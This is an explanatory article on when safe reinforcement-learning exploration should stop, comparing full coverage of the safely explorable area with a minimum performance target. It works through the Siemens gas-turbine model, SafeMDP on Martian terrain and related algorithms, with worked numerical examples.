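# When to stop safe exploration: full coverage of the safely explorable area or a minimum performance target

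## What is safe exploration, and why does it need a stopping rule?

Safe exploration is the branch of machine learning that studies how to try unfamiliar behaviour without causing damage. A system learning to control a gas turbine or a robot can find out how the machine responds only by acting on it, and some actions would break the machine. A safe exploration method limits what the system may try. A stopping rule, which some engineers call an abort criterion, is the condition that ends exploration.

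Exploration can stop at full coverage or at a minimum performance target. Full coverage means that the system has explored the whole safely explorable area, which consists of every state it can reach from a safe start, and leave again, without breaking a safety limit. With a performance target, exploration ends as soon as the data yield a way of running the machine that meets the target, even if large safe regions remain unvisited.

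There is surprisingly little research on when to stop exploring. Placed and Castellanos (2022), writing about robots that map unknown surroundings, call this decision a fundamental problem that had received no attention in recent years. Yet each additional trial adds to the risk of damage and the amount of interaction, which Dawood, in *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning From MPC-Guidance to Learned Regulators*, counts among the main barriers to using learned control on robots.

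### States, rewards and policies

These methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the machine is in some state, such as a certain fuel supply and level of vibration. The system picks an action, the machine moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The state, action, reward and next state together make up a transition. A policy is a rule that sets which action to take in each state. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the setup is called a Markov decision process.

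The usual aim is a policy with the highest expected return. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the return as the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. To find such a policy, the system must sometimes take actions whose results it cannot foresee, and it commonly chooses some of them at random. García and Fernández object that random actions can damage the machine and waste a great deal of time in regions irrelevant to the task. Most work on safe exploration addresses the damage, but even a perfectly safe method can spend most of its trials in regions that no good policy would visit.

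The system has to estimate whatever it does not know, and its estimates can be wrong. A confidence bound is a lower or upper limit on an unknown value, computed from the data, that holds except with a chosen failure probability δ. Suppose that a measure of safety must stay at or above 0, and that the data for an untried state give an estimate of 0.3 with a lower bound of 0.1 at δ = 0.05. The system may go there, because such a bound is too high at most one time in twenty. If the lower bound were −0.1, the system would have to stay away and collect more data nearby, even with the same estimate of 0.3. In a doctoral thesis, Berkenkamp (2019) builds algorithms that explicitly model their uncertainty, so that rigorous safety guarantees hold during learning.

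Learning a policy and exploring need not happen at the same time. In offline learning, an algorithm computes the policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions, without further trials on the machine. García and Fernández describe a form of this in which the transitions come from a teacher's demonstrations, and they regard it as safe because the learner does not experiment on the real system. The transitions can also come from safe exploration. In that case, the stopping rule determines when exploration ends and policy learning begins, and the algorithm can use only the data collected by then.

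### When is a state dangerous?

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues at Siemens described an early method with all the necessary parts in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They point out that earlier work on risk either assumed the machine's behaviour was known in advance or allowed some undesirable states during exploration. The one exception they name is apprenticeship learning, which needs a teacher who already acts safely and preferably close to the optimum. They wanted a system that explores a real plant by itself and never damages it.

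Their definitions start from a safety threshold τ. A transition is fatal if its reward lies below τ, and an action is fatal in a given state if it has any positive probability of producing a fatal transition. From this they derive three kinds of state:

- A state is *supercritical* if no policy that starts there can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur. Nothing need have gone wrong yet. A car at full speed ten metres from a wall is in a supercritical state.
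- A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but at least one of its actions is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. The right actions still lead out of it.
- A state is *safe* if it is neither. No single action can make damage unavoidable from there.

A safe policy takes only safe actions in safe states, and it returns the machine from any critical state to a safe one in a finite number of non-fatal steps. Hans and colleagues call a problem safely explorable if a safe policy exists and exploration begins in a safe state.

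### A gas turbine in two numbers

To test the method, Hans and colleagues wrote BurnSim, a small simulation of a real difficulty with gas turbines. Operators want as much power as possible, but at high power the combustion chamber begins to hum, and heavy humming can wreck the turbine. The state has two parts, fuel *f* (from 0 up to but not including 1) and humming *h* (0 or more). There are three actions: decrease the fuel by 0.05, keep it, or increase it by 0.05. An action that would take the fuel out of its range leaves it unchanged. If *f′* and *h′* stand for fuel and humming after the action, then

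h′ = max(2 · f′ · h, f′/5)

reward = 4 · f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)²

and the safety threshold is τ = −1. The first term of the reward pays for power, and the second subtracts a penalty for humming above its minimum. The factor 2 · f′ does most of the work in the dynamics. At a fuel level of 0.5 it equals 1 and the humming stays where it is. Above 0.5 the humming grows at every step, and below 0.5 it dies down until it reaches its floor of f′/5.

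Hans and colleagues also provide a cautious controller for the model, which increases the fuel when it is at 0.4 or below and decreases it otherwise. The fuel ends up alternating between 0.40 and 0.45, levels at which the humming shrinks by a tenth or a fifth per step.

If we start with no fuel and no humming and choose "increase" every time, the reward rises throughout. The table shows the last four states on that path, calculated from the formulas, and the lowest reward that would follow if the cautious controller took over in each state.

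| Fuel | Humming | Reward on arrival | Lowest reward afterwards | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.58 | 2.55 | 0.56 | safe |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 2.86 | −0.23 | critical |
| 0.90 | 1.76 | 3.14 | −10.82 | supercritical |
| 0.95 | 3.35 | 3.21 | −138.45 | supercritical |

The last row is an example from the Siemens group's patent application, *Method for the Computer-Assisted Exploration of States of a Technical System* (Hans, Schneegass and colleagues, 2010). At fuel 0.95 and humming 3.35 the reward is about 3.2, the best on the whole path, and anyone who watched the reward alone would carry on. If the controller instead starts cutting the fuel at once, after one step the fuel is 0.90, the humming is about 6.0, and the reward is 1.87, which still looks acceptable. After two steps the fuel is 0.85, the humming is about 10.3, and the reward is −1.18, which is below τ, so the second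 step is fatal. No other pair of actions does better. The humming keeps rising while the fuel is above 0.5 and peaks at 59.14, where the reward is −138.45.

On this path the point of no return lies between 0.85 and 0.90, and the reward goes up as the turbine crosses it, so the immediate reward is a poor guide to danger. An explorer has to recognise a doomed state before entering it, using data from states that were not doomed.

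### The safety function and the backup policy

Hans and colleagues use a safety function for this. For any state and action, it estimates the lowest reward that will follow if the system takes the action and a backup policy then takes over. The system may take the action if the estimate is at least τ. The backup policy is a cautious controller, like the one above, used only to return the machine to familiar, safe states.

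The system learns the safety function as it explores. Each time it tries an action and then switches to the backup policy, it records the lowest reward received while that policy brings it back. In the table, adding fuel at 0.80 would produce a record of −0.23, which is acceptable. Adding fuel at 0.85 would produce −10.82, so the system must predict a value well below −1 without trying it. For BurnSim, the system predicts using a quadratic function of fuel and humming, fitted by least squares to the nearest records (ten by default).

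Safety therefore depends on how well the fitted curve extrapolates. The safety function is a single estimate with no confidence bound, and Hans and colleagues list estimating its error among their open questions. The runs they report never crossed the threshold. On a real turbine, though, each new action near the edge of the safe area would carry an unquantified risk, which seems a fair reason to explore no more than the task requires.

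The backup policy can come from two places. Many plants already have a controller, and if it behaves safely it will do. Otherwise the system has to learn one from recorded transitions. Ordinary reinforcement learning will not serve, since the policy with the best return may well run close to disaster. Hans and colleagues therefore change the Bellman equation, the standard equation that ties the value of an action to the values of the actions that can follow it. In the ordinary version, the value of an action is the reward now plus the best value available afterwards. Their version takes the smaller of the two where the ordinary one adds them:

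Qmin(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Qmin(s′, a′) ]

Here *s* is the current state, *a* the action, *s′* a possible next state, *a′* an action available in *s′*, and *R* the reward for the transition. Working from the inside out, the first term is the highest minimum reward that the controller can guarantee from the next state onwards. The formula takes the lower of this value and the reward for the current step, then takes the lowest result across all possible next states. A controller that always picks the action with the highest Qmin therefore maximizes the lowest reward it could receive at any future step, which explains the name max-min.

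A computer solves the equation by repeated substitution. The starting values matter because setting every value to minus infinity satisfies the equation but gives a useless solution. In the patent application, Hans and colleagues start from plus infinity, so the first round sets the values to the actual rewards and later rounds can only lower them.

The application also has a milder form of the equation, which averages over the possible next states where the 2008 paper takes the minimum. This makes no difference in BurnSim, where each action has exactly one outcome, but it could matter a lot on a machine with random behaviour. For example, an action might lead with 90% probability to a future whose lowest reward is 2, and with 10% probability to one whose lowest reward is −5. The strict equation assigns this action −5, while the averaged one assigns it 1.3, which is above τ = −1 even though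 the action can end in a fatal transition. However, García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested a related worst-case learner in a simulated world with a cliff and random outcomes, and found it extremely pessimistic.

The backup policy also affects how much the system explores. In a second experiment on the same turbine, Hans and colleagues learned the backup policy from a teacher's run of just 324 transitions. This policy reduced the humming more slowly than the ready-made controller did, so the lowest rewards recorded were worse, the safety function ruled out actions earlier, and the system covered a smaller area. When such a system runs out of permitted actions, it has reached the limit set by its backup policy and safety function, but the safe region may extend further.

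### Exploring level by level

With a safety function and a backup policy in hand, a system could wander about in any order. Hans and colleagues prefer to widen the explored area gradually, and they give every state a level that records how many exploratory steps separate it from the starting region. As the patent application sets it out, the procedure runs like this:

1. The system starts in a safe region and follows the backup policy until it settles at a resting point or in a small area. Every state on the way gets level 0.
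2. The system looks for a state on the current level that still has an untried action. If the present state has none, it plans a route to one that does.
3. The safety function checks the action. If the forecast is below τ, the system marks the action as unsafe and lets the backup policy bring the machine home. Otherwise it takes the action.
4. If the action leads to a new state, that state gets the level of the previous one plus 1, and the backup policy takes over. It also takes over if the action leads to a familiar state on a higher level. New states that turn up on the way home keep the level of the state before them, since following the backup policy does not make matters less safe.
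5. Once every state on the current level has run out of untried actions, the system moves up to the next level and goes back to step 2.

Step 2 requires route planning because a machine cannot jump directly to the state it needs to test. Hans and colleagues offer two solutions. In the first, the system builds a map as it explores, with states as points and actions as links, and searches the map for a path. This works when the outcome of every action is certain and there are few states. In the second, the system groups similar states and treats route planning as a small reinforcement learning problem, with a reward of 1 for reaching a target and 0 otherwise.

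Steps 1 to 5 do not depend on how the data will be used. The procedure explores unusual states, such as low fuel with moderate humming, as thoroughly as the states where a good policy would operate. This suits its stated purpose, which is to collect a broad set of observations from which any learning method can start. It also means that, unless the engineers add a stopping rule, the procedure ends only when it has explored every state it can safely reach.

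### Four ways to end

The 2008 paper describes when exploration ends in half a sentence. The system explores until no explorable states are left or until it meets another criterion, such as having enough observations for a policy of the quality the engineers want. In the patent application, Hans and colleagues give four conditions, any of which may end exploration.

Exploration may end at full coverage, when the system has tried all safe actions in all states. An action counts as explored if the system has either carried it out or classed it as impermissible. Coverage therefore depends on how the safety function classifies actions, and an action that it wrongly classes as impermissible still counts as explored.

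Exploration can also stop at a maximum level. This limit is easy to check and keeps the machine within a set number of exploratory steps of its home region, but it is unrelated to the quality of the data.

The third condition is the performance target. At some point during exploration, the engineers compute the best policy that the observations so far support and evaluate it. They stop if it performs as well as they want. Hans and colleagues do not specify how to evaluate a policy that may never have run on the machine, or how often to pause exploration to check.

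Exploration may also end when new observations no longer change the policy significantly. This rule does not require a numerical performance target to be set in advance. But the policy may have stopped changing either because it is as good as the machine permits or because the latest trials all took place in regions that do not affect it. An explorer that proceeds level by level will visit many such regions.

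Hans and colleagues name complete exploration of the safely explorable area as the obvious example of a stopping rule, but add that in practice it will "frequently be barely able to be implemented", so that reaching a desired minimum performance is "more sensible". The awkward English is a translation, and the same remark appears in the German paper that the group contributed to a December 2007 workshop, in *Proceedings 17. Workshop Computational Intelligence*, edited by Mikut and Reischl (2007). The German paper uses *zweckmäßiger* for "more sensible", which is closer to "better suited to the purpose". Neither version gives a reason for the remark or proposes a figure for the minimum.

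Siemens did not try to protect the idea of a stopping condition. The European patent was granted on 21 November 2012 (European Patent Office, Global Patent Index, 2012) and the US patent on 23 July 2013 (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2013), both under the same title. The US patent's sixteen claims cover the safety function, the backup policy, the levels and the route planning, but none contains a condition for ending exploration.

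The group did not follow its own advice in the experiments either. The run that used the map of states and the ready-made controller continued for about 52,000 steps, until nothing was left to explore, and the policies learned from its data came very close to the best possible one. Exploring this thoroughly is feasible on BurnSim because the model has only two state variables. One takes only twenty values, and the researchers rounded the other to the nearest fiftieth.

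## When does the safely explorable area count as fully explored?

On the turbine model, Hans and colleagues' system finished exploring when it had tried or ruled out every action in every state on its map. But a rover on rough ground may have thousands of squares to check, and its sensors return a slightly different reading each time. Checking every square once would take a long time and still leave doubt, so the rover's program needs to decide when to stop based on how much uncertainty remains.

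Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, provide a test for full exploration. They prove that their algorithm, SafeMDP, explores the whole area it can safely reach. As far as they know, this was the first such proof for a Markov decision process with a safety constraint.

### What the explorer must know at the start

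SafeMDP works on a finite set of states, such as the squares of a map. It is given in advance the state each action leads to, but not the safety measure g(s), a number for each state *s* that must stay at or above the threshold τ. Unlike Hans and colleagues' safety function, which forecasts the worst reward still to come, g(s) describes only the state itself. The flat floor of a crater can therefore have a high value even if no vehicle could climb out.

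The explorer also needs a safe seed, a set of states known to be safe before exploration begins. One square is enough if the rover can stay there.

Finally, the safety measure has to be reasonably smooth. If it could jump by any amount from one square to the next, readings on one square would give no information about its neighbours, and a square could only be checked by driving onto it. SafeMDP uses smoothness through both a statistical model called a Gaussian process and a limit on how fast the measure can change.

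### Confidence bounds from noisy readings

A Gaussian process treats the unknown safety measure as a random function whose values at nearby states tend to be similar. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly this similarity fades with distance. Given some readings, the model yields an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state, visited or not. The standard deviation is small near the readings and large far from them. The program turns the two numbers into an interval:

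μ(s) ± √β · σ(s)

A larger β makes the explorer more cautious by giving wider intervals, which are more likely to contain the true value. Let l(s) be the lower end of the interval, u(s) the upper end, and w(s) = u(s) − l(s) its width. After each reading, the program keeps only the part of the new interval that overlaps the old one, so the intervals can only shrink, and a square that has passed the safety test never fails it later.

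### From one square to its neighbours

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its value changes by at most a fixed amount L per unit of distance. For two states *s* and *s′* at distance d(s, s′), this means

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

Suppose the squares are 1 metre apart, τ = 0 and L = 0.5 per metre. If the lower bound on the measure is 0.7 on square A, the measure must be at least 0.2 on the neighbouring square B, so B is safe even though the rover has never been there. If the lower bound on A is only 0.4, the measure on B could be as low as −0.1, and the rover has to stay away from B. In this example, a square's neighbours are known to be safe once its lower bound reaches 0.5.

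The program runs this check with both ends of the interval. A state *s* passes the cautious version if some state *s′* already in the safe set satisfies

l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ τ

States that pass, and that the rover can also reach and leave again, form the pessimistic safe set, and the rover may enter only these states. The same calculation with u(s′) in place of l(s′) gives the optimistic safe set, which contains every state that may still turn out to be safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) uses both sets. Every state outside the optimistic set is unsafe with high probability or cannot be reached safely, so only states in the optimistic set but not in the pessimistic one are still in question.

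### Getting there and back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use skiing to illustrate the problem of return. A careful skier avoids a slope that leads into a valley without a lift, however pleasant the slope is. They point out that most exploration algorithms with strong guarantees assume an ergodic process, in which some policy can lead from any state to any other. A machine that can break or get stuck violates this assumption.

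SafeMDP therefore applies two further tests before it admits a state to the pessimistic set:

- *Reachability*: a single action must lead to the state from the previous safe set.
- *Returnability*: a path must lead from the state back to the previous safe set, and every state along it must pass the cautious safety test. The path can be of any length.

Hans and colleagues needed a backup policy to return the turbine to a safe state. SafeMDP doesn't need one because the result of each action is known in advance, so it can compute the way back. It also takes less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which solves a large optimization problem at every step.

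### Expanders and the stopping rule

Most readings inside the safe area would not enlarge it, so the program looks for expanders, which are states in the pessimistic set where a good enough reading could certify at least one new state. In the example with L = 0.5, suppose the interval for square A runs from 0.4 to 0.9 and its neighbour B is still uncertified. A is an expander because a true value of 0.5 or more would certify B. If further readings narrow the interval to 0.41 to 0.46, A stops being an expander, because no further measurement of A could certify B.

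One round of SafeMDP goes as follows:

1. The program updates the intervals and the pessimistic safe set.
2. It lists the expanders and picks the one with the widest interval, where a reading is most informative.
3. The rover drives there along the shortest path through certified squares and takes a reading.
4. If there are no expanders left, or if the widest interval among them is at most ε, exploration ends. Otherwise the next round begins.

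The engineers choose the accuracy ε in advance. It has to be greater than zero because noisy readings never determine a value exactly. Wachi and Sui call this rule the typical termination condition in their algorithm, which also has a test that can end exploration sooner.

Under this rule, the area counts as fully explored once the program has determined which states it can certify as safe. The rover does not have to visit every safe square. A square ten metres from the nearest uncertified one is an expander only if its upper bound is at least 5, so once the intervals are reasonably narrow, the rover takes its readings near the edge of the known area. The reward in many of the safe states may still be largely unknown.

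### The completeness theorem

Turchetta and colleagues proved that this procedure is safe and finishes in a limited number of measurements. Wachi and Sui restate the theorem with a limit on the number of time steps, including those spent travelling. Let S₀ be the safe seed, and let R̄₀(S₀) be the set of states that an explorer could certify from the seed if every reading were exact. Let R̄_ε(S₀) be the smaller set that it could certify if it knew each value only to within ε. The theorem defines t* as the smallest whole number for which

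t* / (β_t* · Γ_t*) ≥ C · |R̄₀(S₀)| · D(M) / ε², where C = 8 / log(1 + 1/σₙ²)

If the safety measure meets the smoothness assumptions, two statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The explorer never enters a state where g(s) is below τ, and at some time no later than t* its pessimistic safe set X satisfies

R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ X ⊆ R̄₀(S₀)

So X contains everything that the explorer could certify with accuracy ε, and nothing that it could not certify even with perfect readings. The time limit depends on the following quantities:

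- |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of states in the larger set. Twice as many states double the right-hand side.
- D(M) is the diameter of the process, roughly the number of steps that the longest trip between two states takes. The original theorem has no such factor because it counts only measurements.
- σₙ is the noise in the readings. The constant C is about 1.7 for σₙ = 0.1 and about 11.5 for σₙ = 1.
- Γ_t is the most information that *t* readings could give about the safety measure. It is larger if the measure can change sharply between neighbouring states.
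- β_t is the caution factor from the intervals, which grows with Γ_t and with the certainty that the engineers demand.

The accuracy ε has the strongest effect. Halving it multiplies the right-hand side by four, and t* grows by somewhat more than a factor of four because β and Γ on the left also increase with time.

For an open grid of 20 × 20 squares, all of them safe, with a longest trip of 38 moves, σₙ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 2.6 million, and t* is that number multiplied by β and Γ. With ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 10.5 million. These are worst-case limits and a real run could be far shorter, so they are of little use for predicting when a rover will finish exploring the 400 squares.

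### How complete is "complete"?

The two sets in the theorem can differ. In the earlier example, square A can be used to certify its neighbour B if A's true value is at least 0.5. Suppose the true value is 0.52 and readings have narrowed the interval to between 0.47 and 0.55. A is still an expander, but its interval is only 0.08 wide. If ε = 0.1 and all other expanders have equally narrow intervals, exploration ends with B uncertified, although a few more readings on A might have been enough to certify it. A's true value would have to exceed 0.6 for the theorem to guarantee that B will be certified from A.

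The explorer can miss more than a thin strip along the edge, because it builds the safe set step by step and each newly certified state can help certify the next. If B is a narrow pass with a wide plain behind it, the explorer misses the plain as well. A small change in ε can therefore greatly change the area explored.

Even R̄₀(S₀) may leave out safe states. A square with a true value of 0.3 is well above the threshold, but if none of its neighbours reaches 0.5, the Lipschitz test can never certify it. An explorer with a lower but still valid L could go further. The theorem therefore covers only the states that the explorer can show to be safe under its assumptions.

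The guarantee also covers only ground connected to the safe seed. SafeMDP adds a state only if one action leads there from a certified state, so it can't reach an area behind an unbroken line of dangerous squares. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) note in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that an explorer would have to start again inside a separate region to explore it. For a rover, someone would have to know a safe spot in that region and place the rover there.

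### A rover on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of Mars with a resolution of one metre. They chose an area of 120 by 70 metres, or 8,400 squares. One corner had a hill that the simulated rover could not climb, and another had a crater that it could not leave. The rover started on fairly flat ground and could move up, down, left or right.

The real rover they modelled can climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the threshold at 25°, which allows a climb of about 0.47 metres from one square to the next. A slope can be safe to descend but unsafe to climb, so they attached the safety measure to moves between squares. They modelled the heights with a Gaussian process, and the readings had noise of 0.075 metres.

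They gave every method 525 rounds, or fewer if it attempted an unsafe move, and compared SafeMDP with four alternatives:

- A version that ignored the way back soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target.
- A version without safety limits drove across the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move.
- A rover that moved at random explored for a while before it, too, attempted an unsafe move.
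- A version that respected safety and return but did not look for expanders stayed safe and covered only a small part of the area.

SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in the same number of rounds, without an unsafe move. The comparison is good evidence for using expanders, because the version without them took its readings on uncertain squares that did not help expand the safe area. It does not test the stopping rule, because the researchers fixed the number of rounds beforehand and the area was still not fully explored at the end.

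The rover also took more risk than the theorem allows. Turchetta and colleagues set β to a constant 2, so the intervals extended 1.4 standard deviations either side of the estimate. If the model is right, the lower bound is then too high for about 8% of states. The theorem uses a β that contains the term 300 · γ_t · log³(t/δ), where γ_t is the information quantity written above as Γ_t. With δ = 0.05 and γ_t = 1, this term alone is about 8,000 at the first reading, and the interval would extend about 90 standard deviations either side. With intervals that wide, the rover would probably never have left its starting point. Turchetta and colleagues say that the constant is meant to give safety in each round separately, while the theorem covers all rounds together.

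### Measuring the whole safe set

The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows as the cube of the number of readings. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the readings taken within a distance λ of each state. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps running totals for every state, so each new reading takes the same short time to process.

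CoLSAFE-MDP also changes the definitions. A state is an expander if one action leads from it to a state that is in the optimistic set but not yet in the pessimistic one. When no expanders remain, the explorer goes to the most uncertain state anywhere in the pessimistic set. It stops only when every interval in that set is narrow enough. CoLSAFE-MDP therefore has to measure the interior of the safe area, where SafeMDP could leave wide intervals.

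Half the width of an interval, which is also the largest error it allows for, has two parts:

half-width = L · λ + noise term

More readings shrink the noise term but not the L · λ term, which is there because the average includes readings from up to λ away, where the true value may differ by as much as L · λ. The table shows the formula's results for the settings Murali and colleagues used on a 20 × 20 grid (L = 0.08, λ = 1, noise 0.04, δ = 0.05).

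| Readings within distance λ | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.142 |
| 100 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.086 |
| no limit | 0.080 |

The first ten readings account for most of the reduction in the interval's half-width. No amount of data brings the half-width down to 0.080, so exploration would never end if the engineers asked for intervals no wider than 0.15. They could choose a smaller λ, but then fewer readings would count towards each state.

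For any target above this floor, Murali and colleagues prove that exploration ends after at most

D · |S| · N

moves. Here D is the longest of the shortest paths between any two certified states, |S| is the number of states, and N is the number of nearby readings that brings an interval down to the target. The proof is a short counting argument. The explorer can choose each state as its destination at most N times, since after that the interval is narrow enough, and each trip takes at most D moves.

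On an open 20 × 20 grid without diagonal moves, the longest trip, from corner to opposite corner, takes 19 + 19 = 38 moves. With 400 states and an assumed N of 10, the limit is 38 × 400 × 10 = 152,000 moves. This assumes that every reading requires a trip across the whole grid and that no reading gives information about neighbouring squares. If the grid were already known to be safe, a rover could sweep it row by row and take ten readings on every square in about 4,000 steps.

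The limit is much easier to work out than t*, but Murali and colleagues do not prove that the final safe set contains everything that could be certified. This gap affects their other main result, that the policy learned afterwards is close to the best safe one. Their proof assumes that the program could have chosen the best safe policy, which is true only if the certified set includes the states that policy visits. Their figures for the size of the safe set also need care, because in a comparison with Wachi and Sui's method on Martian terrain, they report 1,979 certified states on a grid with only 1,600 squares.

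### When the machine's behaviour is unknown

SafeMDP and CoLSAFE-MDP both assume that the result of every action is known, but engineers rarely know this exactly for a physical machine. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) start with a rough model and a policy that keeps the machine stable within a small region. The system collects data there, improves the model, and adjusts the policy so that it can recover from a larger set of states. In a small illustration, it reached the largest safe region after 30 trials. The authors prove that their approach achieves what they call a "natural notion of full exploration", although the safe area is no longer fixed because a better policy makes more states safe.

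Yang and colleagues build a definition of the end point on this mutual dependence. Their uncertain model lists, for each state and action, every next state that is still possible. A feasible zone is a set of state–action pairs from which the machine can stay within its limits forever, whichever of the possible outcomes occurs. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. The program computes the largest feasible zone under the current model.
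2. The system tries every state and action in that zone and records the true outcomes. The program then uses Lipschitz continuity to rule out possible outcomes elsewhere.

If one action leads to position 0 and L = 1.5, for instance, a state–action pair at distance 1 cannot lead to a position beyond 1.5. Ruling out outcomes enlarges the feasible zone, which provides more data. Exploration reaches equilibrium when both the zone and the model stop changing. With finitely many states and actions, this happens after a finite number of rounds. There is no ε because Yang and colleagues assume that each action always has the same outcome and that the system observes this outcome exactly.

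They ran their tests in simulation, so they could compare the final zone with the largest one possible under the true model. The table gives their results for three standard control problems. The double integrator is a simple system with a position and a speed, and its true Lipschitz constant is 1.73.

| Task | L used | Rounds until nothing changed | Share of the true maximum zone |
|---|---|---|---|
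| Double integrator | 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator | 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |
| Pendulum | 3.00 | 14 | 52.05% |
| Unicycle | 3.00 | 10 | 95.78% |

On the double integrator, exploration ended with 1% of the available zone when L was set to 2.00, about 16% too high. The algorithm worked as designed, but with this estimate it could rule out too few outcomes to extend the zone, so the zone and the model stopped changing. Limited initial knowledge had a similar effect. When the true behaviour was initially known only within a radius of 1 around the resting point, the final zone was 0.44% of the maximum, compared with 100% for a radius of 2.

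An engineer working on a real machine could not calculate the last column, because it requires the true model. Exploration would end with the same signal whether it had covered everything or stalled at 1%. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high estimate of L and lowering it until the zone is useful, without going below the true value. This is sensible, but the engineer does not know the true value either, and an estimate below it could make the system unsafe.

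They suggest that the pendulum's share may be low either because the equilibrium is itself smaller than the true maximum or because the program stopped short of the equilibrium. Ruling out every impossible outcome is computationally intractable, so their practical algorithm uses a simpler test that misses some of them.

### No informative policy left

With continuous states, a program cannot check the squares of a map one by one. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the end of exploration in terms of policies. Their system works in episodes of fixed length, and before each one the program looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets two constraints:

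- *Safety*: the expected total cost of the episode must stay below a limit. The program draws many possible models of the machine and requires the policy to satisfy a slightly stricter limit in all of them.
- *Exploration*: the model's uncertainty, added up along the predicted course of the episode, must reach a certain minimum.

If the most rewarding safe policy already passes through unfamiliar states, the exploration constraint has no effect. Otherwise it forces the choice of a more informative policy. Exploration ends when no policy meets both constraints. Vignola and colleagues show that, with high probability, some policy always meets the safety constraint, so at that point every policy that meets it would pass almost entirely through familiar states. The program then drops the exploration constraint and returns the policy with the highest predicted reward.

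This is still a form of full coverage. The search favours high-reward policies, but exploration cannot end while any safe policy, even one with low reward, would provide enough new information. States that no safe policy visits within an episode do not need to be covered. The safety constraint is also weaker than a threshold on every state, because it limits only the average cost, and a single episode may exceed that limit.

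Vignola and colleagues limit the number of episodes to the smallest n̄ for which

n̄ ≥ C · γ³ / ε²

where C is a constant that depends on the problem, γ measures how much information n̄ episodes could provide, and ε is the permitted loss of reward compared with the best policy. As in SafeMDP, halving ε multiplies the limit by at least four. The comparison covers only policies that meet the cost limit with some margin and that the system can reach from its initial safe policies through a series of small changes, each of which leaves the policy safe. A better way of driving a car may exist, but if every gradual route to it passes through unsafe driving, the guarantee does not include it.

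The proof assumes that the program can determine when no suitable policy exists. On a complex machine, the program has to search for one with a numerical optimizer, and a failed search does not prove that none exists.

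## Why is full coverage rarely reached in practice?

Exploring the whole safe area is barely feasible in practice. One reason, suggested by Hans and colleagues' own experiments, is the number of trials it takes. Later work adds three more: safety requires caution, engineers do not know some of the constants, and having to try everything is dangerous.

### Too many states to visit

BurnSim, the turbine model, has only two state variables, but Hans and colleagues needed about 52,000 steps before nothing remained to explore. In that run, they planned routes on a map of states. In a second run, they grouped similar states into clusters and used reinforcement learning to learn the routes. That run took about 98,000 steps and covered a smaller area.

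Many of these steps produced nothing new. After each new state, the system returned to states it had already explored, then had to travel to the next untried action. Clustering made this travel less reliable. At a fuel level of 0.70, for example, humming values of 0.992 and 1.008 both round to 1.00. Adding fuel takes the first to 1.488 and the second to 1.512, which belong to different clusters, so a planned route can end in the wrong cluster. Hans and colleagues attribute the extra steps to this effect and a weaker backup policy.

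The map avoids this problem, but according to the patent application, it cannot handle more than a few thousand states. The table shows how quickly a system passes that limit as variables are added, if each variable takes 20 values, as fuel does in BurnSim.

| State variables | States | Time to visit each state once, at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 160,000 | 44 hours |
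| 6 | 64 million | 2 years |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 320,000 years |

Six variables are not many for a real turbine. The application's list of quantities that can describe a turbine includes power, fuel supply, pressure, temperature, humming and acceleration in the combustion chamber, which makes six with a single measurement of each. The explorer would also have to try several actions in each state, repeat noisy readings and travel between states.

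Smoothness reduces the number of readings needed, because each reading also gives information about nearby states. But even if one reading were enough for a block of states four values wide in every direction, six variables with five blocks along each would still require 5⁶ = 15,625 readings, and ten variables would require almost 10 million.

Engineers who tune controllers face the same growth. They often use Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results to choose the next setting to test. SafeOpt, a popular safe version, works through a grid of settings and, like SafeMDP, uses a Gaussian process and a Lipschitz limit to decide which ones it may try. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) call such grids impractical for more than three parameters.

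A coarser grid has fewer points, but it makes safety harder to prove. With ten parameters, even three values each give 59,049 settings, and neighbouring values are half the range apart. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1 and L = 1, a setting can certify a neighbour only if its lower bound is at least 0.5 above the threshold. With 20 values per parameter, a margin of about 0.05 would be enough. With more than ten parameters, safe methods may therefore struggle to expand the safe region at all, as *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes.

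Random disturbances increase the number of trials further, because one run is no longer enough to tell whether a control is safe. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, study a system with such disturbances and stop when the uncertainty is below a limit η for every control they can certify as safe. In an example with very smooth behaviour, they need at most on the order of 1/η³ rounds, and the number of repetitions per round grows as the cube of the number of rounds. In the worst case, halving η therefore multiplies the rounds by 8 and the repetitions per round by 512, which makes about 4,100 times as many runs in total.

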